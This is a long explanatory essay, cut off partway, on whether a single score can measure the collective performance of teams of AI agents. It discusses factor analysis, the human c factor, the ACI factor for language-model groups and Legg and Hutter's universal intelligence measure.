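# Can one number describe the collective cognitive performance of a system of interacting AI agents?

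## What a single score for a group of agents would have to measure

An agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment, together with the rules that organise them. The agents are usually language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, and people who have to choose between teams want a number to compare them by. Some researchers have proposed a scalar score, a single number that would describe a whole system roughly as IQ describes a person. Whether such a score can work depends on which of several quite different things people want it to measure.

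A single score for a group of agents would have to measure the answers they reach together. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reports an early experiment, gives the example of two copies of a chatbot working on the same problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. One agent muddled the algebra, tried out some values and answered 225. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. Each then read the other's solution and tried again. The first agent now had the rubies right but the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. After one more exchange both agents answered 595, which is the system's joint answer.

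The rules of interaction matter as much as the agents do. They set who reads whom, how many rounds the agents get, and how several final answers become one. When Du and colleagues reworded the instructions so that agents held on more stubbornly to their own solutions, the same model debated for longer and reached better answers. *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a network in which each agent answers alone, reads its neighbours' answers, and revises its own. A fixed rule then combines the answers from the last round. Changing the network creates a different system, which may deserve a different score.

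Interaction distinguishes a group's performance from the result of a poll. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* separates the achievements of collaborating groups from the "wisdom of crowds", which pools independent judgments, often by averaging them. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. MoltBook, a platform where AI agents post and comment, has a very large population of agents but is hardly a group, since 98.4% of the posts studied in *Superminds Test* (2026) drew no comments.

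### Level and gain

"Collective cognitive performance" can mean how well a system performs, which is its level. It can also mean how much better the system performs than its members would if they worked apart on the same budget of computation, which is its gain. Two invented systems show how far these can separate:

| System | Joint answers correct (level) | Members working apart, same budget | Gain |
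|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% | −2 points |
| B | 70% | 50% | +20 points |

A is the better choice for someone who only needs correct answers. But for someone deciding whether the agents' conversation is worth paying for, it matters that A's conversation made its results slightly worse. A single score has to rank one system above the other, and neither ranking is a mistake.

Real systems show the same split. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of four identical agents with as many independent agents as could run on the same amount of computation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that every agent could read in full, agents sharing a message board got 90.9% right, 3.9 points below the share of questions that at least one independent agent answered correctly. On HiddenBench, where each agent holds only part of the decisive facts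 and the facts they all have point to a wrong answer, agents that debated for three rounds got 84.1% right, 10.9 points above the same kind of baseline. The tasks differ, so these figures do not rank the two groups, but they show that a lower level can come with a much larger gain. The baseline is also hard to beat, because it assumes a perfect judge who always picks the right answer if any independent agent has it.

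The phrase "on the same budget" does a lot of work in this definition. In the debate experiments of Du and colleagues, a single agent got 67.0% of arithmetic problems right and a debate among three agents got 81.8%. But three agents over two rounds write six answers where the lone agent writes one, so some of those 14.8 points may come from the extra computation. Later experiments that tried to remove this advantage came out both ways:

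- *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found an evolved team and a single agent level at 0.739, even with the team allowed two to three times the computation.
- *AgentRadio* (2026) reports 62.1% for a four-agent team, against 37.9% for the best of six independent runs at nearly the same cost.

So gain is neither a fiction nor something that comes free with every team. Nor can anyone read it off the level.

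### Two kinds of measure

A single number can estimate a property or define one. A thermometer reading is a reflective measure, which estimates a property that people assume causes the reading. The room's temperature moves the mercury and would be the same without the thermometer. A cost-of-living index is a formative measure, which defines a property by combining items. Statisticians choose a basket of items such as bread, rent and bus fares, weight them and add them up. "The cost of living" means the result of that calculation, rather than a separate cause of the prices.

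*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of measurement by whether the construct (the property of interest) causes its indicators or the indicators cause the construct. The two kinds need different checks. If one ability causes good results on five tasks, the results should rise and fall together, and swapping one task for a similar one should make little difference. In a formative index, where the indicators cause the construct, the items don't have to move together. In a cost-of-living index, for example, bread can get cheaper while rents rise, and dropping rent would change what the index measures.

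One instrument can mix both kinds. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which builds an index of AI adoption in the Gulf states, treats technical infrastructure as an underlying condition that survey answers reflect, and the governance environment as a combination of policies, regulations and guidelines.

The way a score is calculated does not show whether it is a formative variable or a measure of an underlying ability. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for tests designed specifically for AI, describes a formative variable as a weighted score of its indicators. Zhou and colleagues believe they have found an underlying ability, but they also compute each group's score as a weighted average of its task results. The disagreement is about what the average represents, and therefore about what evidence would count against it.

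*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that models' results on two safety benchmarks, AHB and TruthfulQA, correlate at −0.56, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The paper concludes that an average needs components that correlate positively, and that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently doesn't make it coherent. This objection is close to fatal for a reflective score. A defender of a formative index can reply that price indexes are still used even though prices also move in opposite directions. But whoever builds such an index must then justify the choice of components by something other than their correlations.

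Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is claimed to measure. A set of mathematics problems might separate agent systems clearly and still measure mostly the strength of the underlying model, and collaboration very little. Calling the result "collective intelligence" would not make it valid. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a widely used benchmark may be invalid for the purpose at hand. The problem is common even for single models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine their construct validity.

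Reliability is a more modest requirement than validity. Measuring the same system again should give about the same result, but language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. Du and colleagues report 67.0% on arithmetic for the single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote, with uncertainties of 4.7 and 4.6 points. That difference is too small to rank the two, but the debate's 81.8%, with an uncertainty of 2.3 points, is far enough above both to rank it first. A reliable score can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale can give the same weight every morning and be a poor measure of health.

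### How one dimension comes out of many tasks

Anyone who claims that a score is reflective needs evidence that something common lies behind the separate results. The usual tool is factor analysis, which starts with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each task. The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the systems' results on the two tasks rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that the results have no straight-line relationship. Zhou and colleagues tested 108 groups of agents on five tasks. Mathematics and coding correlated at 0.85, while a chess task and a writing task correlated at only 0.09.

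Factor analysis then asks how much of this pattern a single hidden dimension could reproduce. In the simplest model, with all results put on a common scale,

*result on a task = loading of the task × system's position on the factor + remainder*

The loading measures how strongly the task depends on the common dimension. The remainder is whatever is specific to the task, plus luck. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the model predicts that the correlation between two tasks will equal the product of their loadings. When one dimension reproduces the correlations well, researchers call that dimension a general factor, and a system's estimated position on it can serve as its score.

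The familiar model is human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even those with little obvious in common, and he proposed that a general mental ability, *g*, was behind them all. If *g* alone explained the correlation between two subjects, that correlation would equal the product of their loadings on *g*. In his data, classics had a loading of 0.958 and French 0.882, which gives about 0.84, and the observed correlation was 0.83. For pitch discrimination and music, the loadings give 0.43, and the observed correlation was 0.40. IQ tests combine many such results into one number, which psychologists often treat as an estimate of *g*. The first factor typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the differences in people's scores on a battery of tests, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or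 Reading between the Lines?*. A person's position on *g* is relative to other people in some population, so it isn't an amount of anything. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed that positive correlations could arise without a single general ability if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small independent ones.

The choice of statistical procedure also matters. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, will return a leading dimension for any table of data, whether or not that dimension reflects anything real. Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter, because the researcher states in advance which tasks depend on which dimension, then checks whether tasks still correlate once the dimension has been taken into account. *AI Cartography* (2026) argues that researchers need this check before treating a benchmark composite as a valid measure. A factor's label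 can also be misleading. The paper cites a supposed "general knowledge" factor that mattered eight times more for a test of working out what pronouns refer to than for a test of general knowledge.

Group scores are harder to interpret than individual IQ scores because a group's members have abilities of their own. *High-performing teams* therefore distinguishes three possibilities: a factor that belongs to the group itself, group scores that are only individual intelligence "writ large", and a model with several factors. Group results could show one strong dimension in either of the first two cases.

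### What readers would do with the number

People would use a reliable score to rank systems, predict how a system will do on a new task, and find out why a system performs poorly. If a score works for one of these purposes, that is weak evidence that it will work for the others.

Zhou and colleagues predicted the general scores of groups their forecasting model had not seen, using only features such as which language models a group contained and how they were connected. The forecasts accounted for over 80% of the differences between groups. The group that was actually best was typically in the forecast's top three, but not reliably first. The forecasts are therefore excellent for estimating roughly how good a group will be, but less useful to a buyer choosing only one.

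To help with diagnosis, a score would also have to show why a group failed. He and colleagues describe one group in which a single member had the right answer but the majority outvoted it. In a second group, a member had every fact it needed, but a peer talked it out of the right answer. An average of right and wrong answers can't distinguish these failures, because both can lower it by the same amount. Yet the first group needs a different voting rule, while the agents in the second should pass on facts without commentary.

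Even a score designed to describe teamwork may not match a team's results. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test in which agents trade in markets, scores "observable collaboration" by averaging how widely agents spread over different roles and how much they reuse one another's evidence. A team of Qwen3-Max agents scored about 0.52 and a team of GPT-5.4 agents about 0.27. But the Qwen team earned a return 4.39 percentage points lower than a matching single agent, while the GPT team's return was 2.45 points higher than its single-agent counterpart's.

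Every score also depends on the test conditions. On HiddenBench, a group that debated for two rounds got 68.8% of decisions right. The same kind of group, using the same model, got 84.1% with a third round and a hint that the facts were divided among the members. It isn't obvious whether the hint is part of the system or the test.

Anyone can produce a single number by averaging results, so the question is for which uses, systems and conditions a single number supports the conclusions readers will draw from it.

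Researchers have given four main answers:

- Groups have a general factor of ability. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported one for human groups in 2010, the collective intelligence factor or *c*, and Zhou and colleagues report a counterpart for language-model agents, the artificial collective intelligence (ACI) factor.
- A useful index needs no such factor, because its makers can define it openly by choosing the tasks, scales and weights, as statisticians do with the cost of living.
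- The number should measure only what interaction adds; Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing a team's performance by that of a single agent with the same resources, so that anything above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration.
- Several scores are needed, either because collective ability has distinct parts, such as the memory, attention and reasoning that *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* identifies in data from 1,356 human groups, or because different groups suit different work, as *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) concludes from experiments with artificial agents.

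## The view that groups have a general factor of ability

Some groups may be better at thinking together than others, whatever the task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) made this idea precise by defining collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. They treat it as a property of the group and not just of the people in it, so a score that estimates it is reflective.

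The idea could easily have been false. If every task needed its own special skills, a group's results on one task would barely predict its results on another. Results could even correlate negatively if groups that got good at one thing neglected the rest. Research on personality usually finds several independent dimensions and no general one, and group performance might have been similar. Individual intelligence does have a general factor, which makes it very useful to measure. As Woolley and colleagues point out, an intelligence test takes an hour or less and predicts school grades and success in many jobs over a long period. They wanted to know whether a similar test could work for groups.

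### What the human studies found

In their first experiment, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each person first took an individual intelligence test. The groups then brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text together. The researchers chose these tasks from every part of a standard classification of group work so that they would require different kinds of coordination. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer as the criterion task, an outside test that did not count toward the group's score.

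All ten correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral judgment) to 0.50 (visual puzzles and typing), with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' results and the second for only 18%. A model with a single factor also fitted the data well.

The resulting score, *c*, correlated with success at checkers at 0.52. The best single task, typing, correlated at 0.44, so combining the tasks improved the prediction. The members' average intelligence correlated with checkers at 0.18 and the intelligence of the most intelligent member at 0.13, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers then predicted the checkers results from *c* and average intelligence together, which shows how much each contributes when the other stays fixed. The coefficients were 0.51 for *c* and 0.08 for average intelligence.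 This is the strongest single result for the view, because it suggests that testing a group provides information that testing its members doesn't.

The second experiment used 152 groups of two to five people. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. The criterion task was an architectural design problem, and *c* predicted performance on it less well than in the first experiment. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlation as 0.28. Woolley and colleagues also had 63 people do the design problem alone, and their intelligence correlated with their results at 0.33. In groups, the correlation between average intelligence and results was only 0.18, which again was not statistically significant. The comparison fits the view well, since the task was the same and the difference was whether people worked alone or in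 groups. But 0.33 and 0.18 aren't very far apart, and average intelligence had a small correlation of 0.15 with *c* across both experiments.

Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. Three other things did:

- The members' average social sensitivity, meaning how well they read other people's emotions, correlated with *c* at 0.26.
- Unequal conversation correlated with it at −0.41, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower.
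- The proportion of women correlated with it at 0.23, largely because the women in the sample scored higher on social sensitivity.

The evidence on social sensitivity is the weakest of these because it depends on one test of reading emotions from people's eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that many ordinary people score near the top of that test, so it distinguishes poorly between them.

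Later studies by the same researchers repeated the main finding. With a new set of tasks, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found a first factor that explained 49% of the variance in scores for groups that met in person and 41% for groups that communicated only by online text. The online result is encouraging for applying the idea to AI agents, which also work together by exchanging text.

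The largest body of evidence is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and a group's score on that factor predicted its results on criterion tasks outside the test battery. Zhou and colleagues cite the study's average correlation between tasks as 0.28, the same as in Woolley's first experiment. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members collaborated, followed by their individual skill and the group's composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill. The summary adds that the samples included both strangers and people who already worked together,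 and that the researchers found few differences between online and face-to-face groups in what leads to collective intelligence.

If collaboration matters this much, the view has practical appeal. Woolley and colleagues think a group's intelligence should be much easier to raise than a person's, for example by giving the group better tools for working together. They also expect a change that raises *c* to help with many tasks at once, so a manager would not have to test it on each task separately.

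A serious weakness of the human evidence is that Woolley and her collaborators produced most of the successful replications, while every independent attempt covered by *g versus c* partly or completely failed.

### Building 108 groups of language models

In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley discusses how methods developed for people could help shape and evaluate AI. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, had already reported a general factor across the test scores of individual language models. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) scored higher on this factor, though the benefit diminished as models grew.

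Zhou and colleagues tested whether groups of models have such a factor too. They used eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 2, GLM-4 and InternLM2.5. They built groups of three, five or eight agents and connected them in one of three ways. In a decentralised network, every agent reads every other agent's answers. In a centralised network, one central agent exchanges answers with all the others, which don't see one another's answers. In a random network, agents are connected at random. They ran each of the 54 resulting arrangements once with two rounds of answers and once with three, for a total of 108 groups.

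All the groups made of copies of one model used decentralised networks, and all the eight-agent groups contained one copy of each model in a random network. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a group's size from the effects of its network and its mix of models.

Each group did five tasks:

| Task | Benchmark | What the group had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects | Share correct |
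| Mathematics | MATH | Solve mathematics problems | Share correct |
| Game | Chess move validity, from BIG-Bench | Give a legal move for a piece, given the moves so far | Share correct |
| Coding | HumanEval | Write a short function that passes a set of tests | Share that pass |
| Writing | CommonGen-Hard | Write coherent sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts | Share of concepts covered |

A single model averaged between 0.40 and 0.81 on these tasks, so the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard. For the first three tasks, the group's answer was the one most agents gave. Code and prose rarely match word for word, so for those tasks Zhou and colleagues chose the answer whose wording was most similar to all the others.

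The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the figure for groups of people. The first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance and the second for 18.7%. Researchers would usually take these numbers to mean that groups of agents have a stronger general factor than groups of people.

The correlations varied widely, however. Commonsense, mathematics and coding correlated with one another at 0.85 or 0.86. Writing correlated with those three at 0.43 to 0.53, and the chess task correlated with them at 0.34 to 0.52. Much of the factor's strength therefore comes from three tasks whose results were nearly interchangeable.

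Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a single factor could reproduce all the correlations, and they report a good fit. One index of fit, the CFI, was 0.967, where 1 is perfect. But the chi-squared test, which measures whether the remaining mismatch is larger than chance would produce, rejected the single-factor model (p < 0.001). It did not reject the model in either of Woolley's experiments on human groups (p = 0.89 and p = 0.32). Sample size doesn't explain the difference, since her second experiment had more groups than Zhou's. A single factor captures most of the pattern in the agents' results but leaves some systematic mismatch.

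### Calculating an ACI score

To calculate the artificial collective intelligence (ACI) score, Zhou and colleagues first standardise the results on each task, so that 0 is the average group and +1 is one standard deviation above it. (The standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread around the average.) They then weight each standardised result *s* by the task's loading *w*, take the average and rescale it to look like IQ:

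*raw score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)*

*ACI = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean of all raw scores) / (standard deviation of all raw scores)*

The paper doesn't print the loadings, so the following example uses invented ones for an invented group that is good at most things and bad at chess:

| Task | Loading | Standardised result | Loading × result |
|---|---|---|---|
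| Commonsense | 0.9 | +1.0 | +0.90 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| Game | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.50 |
| Coding | 0.9 | +1.0 | +0.90 |
| Writing | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| Total | 3.8 | | +2.05 |

The raw score is 2.05 / 3.8, or about 0.54. The mean raw score is 0, because the standardised results on each task average 0. Given these loadings and the published correlations between tasks, the standard deviation of the raw scores would be about 0.84. The group's ACI is therefore 100 + 15 × 0.54 / 0.84, or about 110.

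A poor result lowers the ACI more when the task has a higher loading. If the group had scored −1.0 in mathematics and +0.5 in chess, with everything else the same, its ACI would be about 107. On the general-factor view, mathematics should count more because it is more closely linked to the general ability, so a poor result in it is stronger evidence that the ability is low.

An ACI of 100 is the average for these 108 groups, so adding better groups to the sample would lower the others' scores. Scores ranged from 53, for three copies of GLM-4, to 121, for five copies of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

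### Predicting results on other tasks

A general ability should show up on tasks that weren't used to measure it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues left out one task at a time, computed each group's ACI from the other four and correlated it with the group's result on the missing task. The correlations were above 0.8 for three tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. Squaring them shows that the score accounted for more than 64% of the variance between groups on the three tasks and about a quarter on the other two. Even the weaker correlations would very rarely arise by chance, but a score that leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained would often put two groups in the wrong order.

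In a harder test, they predicted a group's result on a left-out task without running the group at all. They trained a statistical model on results from the other four tasks to estimate a group's ACI from features such as its members' ability and the shape of its network. The estimated ACI correlated with results on the left-out task at above 0.6 when that task was commonsense, mathematics or coding, and positively for the other two. In every case, it also predicted better than a plain average of the group's actual results on the four training tasks. Defenders of a general factor can cite this against the claim that a simple average would do just as well.

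These tests all use the same five tasks, three of which rank groups almost identically. When coding is left out, commonsense and mathematics remain available to predict it. Woolley's test was tougher in this respect because it used checkers and architectural design, neither of which was part of the battery.

### What raises the score

Zhou and colleagues borrowed their list of possible causes from the human studies, including group size, members' ability and several measures of how members work together. They scored each model's individual ability in the same way as a group's ACI. One measure of teamwork was effort, the number of rounds multiplied by the number of links between agents. Another was skill congruence, the extent to which members contribute in proportion to their ability. In a human group, it would be high if the best mathematician did most of the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues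 measured it in agents as the correlation between each agent's ability and its number of links, so it is high when the strongest models have the most links.

In a model that predicts ACI from these features, skill congruence accounted for more than 50% of the total importance and the members' average ability for 37%. The best member's ability, group size and effort each accounted for less than 5%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how agents interact matters more than how capable they are, and note that Riedl and colleagues found the same for people.

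Their best example compares two five-agent groups that shared four models. The fifth model was InternLM2.5 in the first group and the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B in the second. The second group cost 75% more to run but had a lower ACI, 98.8 compared with 108.4. The first group also had a centralised network with its strongest model in the middle, while the second had a random network.

Three centralised designs allow a cleaner comparison, because Zhou and colleagues kept the same five models and changed only which one was in the middle. In the set that includes the 108.4 group, the two-round ACI ranged from 86.7 to 108.4 depending on the central model. The best centralised version beat the fully connected version of the same group by 10.9 points with fewer messages. In the other two sets of five models, the best centralised version won by only 3.0 and 2.2 points. Organisation clearly matters,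 but the featured example is the most favourable of the three.

The claim that organisation matters more than ability is less convincing. A group of three copies of GLM-4 and a group of three copies of Qwen2.5-72B had the same organisation, but their two-round scores were 53 and 117. Changing the model therefore moved the score by 64 points, about three times as much as changing the central agent did. A feature's importance in a forecasting model measures how useful it is for predicting this particular collection of groups, so it doesn't show which change would help a given group most.

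Another problem is that skill congruence, the correlation between agents' ability and their number of links, is undefined in a fully connected network, where all agents have the same number of links. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this in the 38 of 108 groups that were fully connected. Some of the measure's apparent importance could come from separating these groups from the others.

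Other research gives the general idea some support. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested eight language models on 25 tasks in a simulated environment called CREW-Wildfire. ORCH, a method for organising the agents, improved performance by a broadly similar proportion whichever model the agents used. With ORCH, middle-sized models did better than large ones. The choice of model still had a significant effect, so the paper treats collective intelligence as depending on both the members' capabilities and the structure that coordinates them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) also compares agents with human teams and finds that agents need to share a goal and make complementary contributions. Neither paper tests for a general factor, and good organisation could help with many tasks even if no such factor existed.

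### Designing systems with predicted ACI

If ACI measures a general ability, engineers should be able to use it to build groups that cope well with unfamiliar tasks. Existing design methods usually look for the network that gets the best results on a particular task. The danger is that they find a network that suits the peculiarities of that task and does worse elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed what the design method tries to maximise:

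*performance on the training tasks + λ × predicted ACI of the network*

The number λ sets how much general ability counts compared with results on the training tasks. At λ = 0 the method works as before. With a higher λ, it can choose a network that does slightly worse on the training tasks if that network is forecast to do better in general.

They added this term to two methods. GPTSwarm adjusts the probability that each pair of agents is connected, and G-Designer trains a neural network to generate the connections. Both had to connect eight agents, one for each model. In each test they used four tasks for the design, with the ACI forecast also trained only on those four, and measured the group's performance on the fifth:

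| Task left out | GPTSwarm | With predicted ACI | G-Designer | With predicted ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Game | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Coding | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Writing | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

All ten results improved, by 1.1% to 12.3% of the original score and by 4.6% on average. Most of the gains are small, at one to four percentage points, and the largest, ten points in mathematics, raises the average considerably. Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error, so any one of the smaller gains could be luck, though luck is less likely to explain all ten improvements.

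This is probably the paper's most useful result. It doesn't prove that a general ability exists, since any feature that tends to help on several tasks, such as putting strong models in well-connected positions, could improve a design in the same way. The lack of proof may not matter to an engineer.

The result also helps reconcile a general ability with the assumption, made in much research on agent systems, that the best network depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues argue that ACI describes a group's potential, while its actual performance also depends on what the task requires. In their data, teamwork contributed more to writing, and individual ability contributed more to chess. A designer could follow the general principle of connecting strong agents well and still adjust the details for each task.

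### Small groups and old models

Zhou and colleagues list three limits of their work. They have no theory of what produces the factor. They suggest that agents' understanding of one another may be involved, but they didn't measure it. They tested only groups that exchange and revise answers, so the results may not hold for teams that divide a job into parts or use software tools. And all their groups had fewer than ten agents.

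The age of the models is another limit. The experiment appeared in July 2026, but its version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older still. Newer models could change the result in either direction. If all groups got nearly everything right on these five tasks, a general factor would have few differences to explain, and researchers would need harder tasks to look for one. The gap between the weakest and strongest models also affects the correlations, because a group of weak models will tend to do badly at everything.

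No replication with current models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest recent work is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), which compares 260 configurations on six benchmarks while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. It builds a model that predicts how well agent systems perform, but its purpose is to find out when several agents beat one strong agent, not whether results on many tasks share a single factor.

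### What the view predicts

The view holds that a group has a stable ability, that this ability partly comes from how the members work together, and that a score from a modest number of tasks can estimate it. This is a stronger claim than that good groups tend to be good at several things. Groups can have narrower abilities as well. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, for instance, finds a hierarchy of abilities in the same 22 human studies that Riedl and colleagues used.

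This view leads to three testable predictions. A group's score should predict its results on thinking tasks quite unlike those in the battery. Groups should rank in roughly the same order on a battery of different but equally varied tasks. And if engineers raise a group's score by reorganising the group, it should also improve on tasks that nobody considered when making the change.

The most important prediction is that the group's score should add information beyond how capable each member is. Woolley and colleagues tested this directly by comparing *c* with the members' intelligence as predictors of success at checkers. Zhou and colleagues don't report the equivalent test for ACI. They show that ACI predicts results on a missing task, but not that it does so better than the average ability of the group's models.

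## The view that an index can be defined without a general factor

The makers of a cost-of-living index decide whose spending they want to follow, then choose the items in the basket and their weights to match. An index of agent systems could work the same way. Suppose a company wants a team of agents to fix software and answer customers' emails. It could test several teams on both jobs, weight the results by how much of each job it needs done, and add them up. The score would help the company choose a team even if the teams that were best at fixing software were worst at answering emails.

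An index defined without a general factor is formative, meaning that its tasks and weights define it, so it doesn't need the positive correlations between task scores that Woolley, Zhou and their colleagues looked for. It does need a stated purpose, and tasks and weights that suit that purpose. However, a good score on such an index gives no reason to expect good results on tasks unlike those in the battery.

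### A score over every computable task

The most ambitious index of this kind covers every task that a computer could set. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

*Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

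- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which sends the agent those observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, from 0 to 1.
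- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer that the user of the formula has to choose.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ is the agent's score.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial produces the same four numbers but continues with 58, which an intelligence test would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reasoning as a basis for the formula.

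A toy version with three environments shows what the weights do. All the numbers are invented, and real environments would need far longer programs:

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | All-rounder's reward | Chess specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 6 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The all-rounder scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.016 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The specialist scores about 0.14, although its plain average reward is higher (0.57 against 0.50). Legg and Hutter want this result. They point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher.

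Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on the agent's internal workings, so a whole team could count as the agent π if it received observations and produced joint actions. But the score would measure how well the team performs, not how much it gains from working as a team. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of the definition, so a team of ten agents would not score lower for using ten times as much computation as one.

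Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating the score by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the program's length.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take only 1 bit to describe, the coin game 3 and the maze 4. The weights would then be 0.5 for chess, 0.125 for the coin game and 0.0625 for the maze. The all-rounder's score would fall to 0.19 and the specialist's would rise to 0.56, reversing their ranking even though neither played differently.

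Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing the machine can change K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. They expected the effect to be minor when comparing highly intelligent agents using simple reference machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under those machines, an agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below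 0.001.

They use similar constructions to prove that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score as close as you like to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

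One could avoid choosing weights by ranking one agent above another only when it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this never happens across all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. No one has found a natural reference machine that everyone should use, either. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

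Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. The proofs show that the mathematics allows absurd rankings, but not that ordinary choices of machine produce them. That is still enough to refute Legg and Hutter's claim that universal intelligence doesn't depend on any subjective criteria.

Practical indices can be defended against this objection because their makers declare the weights and don't claim they are universal. A chess club looking for a sparring partner should give chess most of the weight, and the specialist's victory would then be the right result. Anyone who disagrees with published weights can recalculate the score with different ones. With a finite battery, a team that beats another on every task also scores higher overall under any positive weights. Developers could still choose weights that favor their own system, and declaring the weights does little to prevent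 this unless they do it before they see the results.

### Scoring groups on a grid

In 2015, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues began to apply these ideas to groups of artificial agents, and they published detailed results in *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016). They used the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, a practical test, based on the same theory, that the tester can stop at any time.

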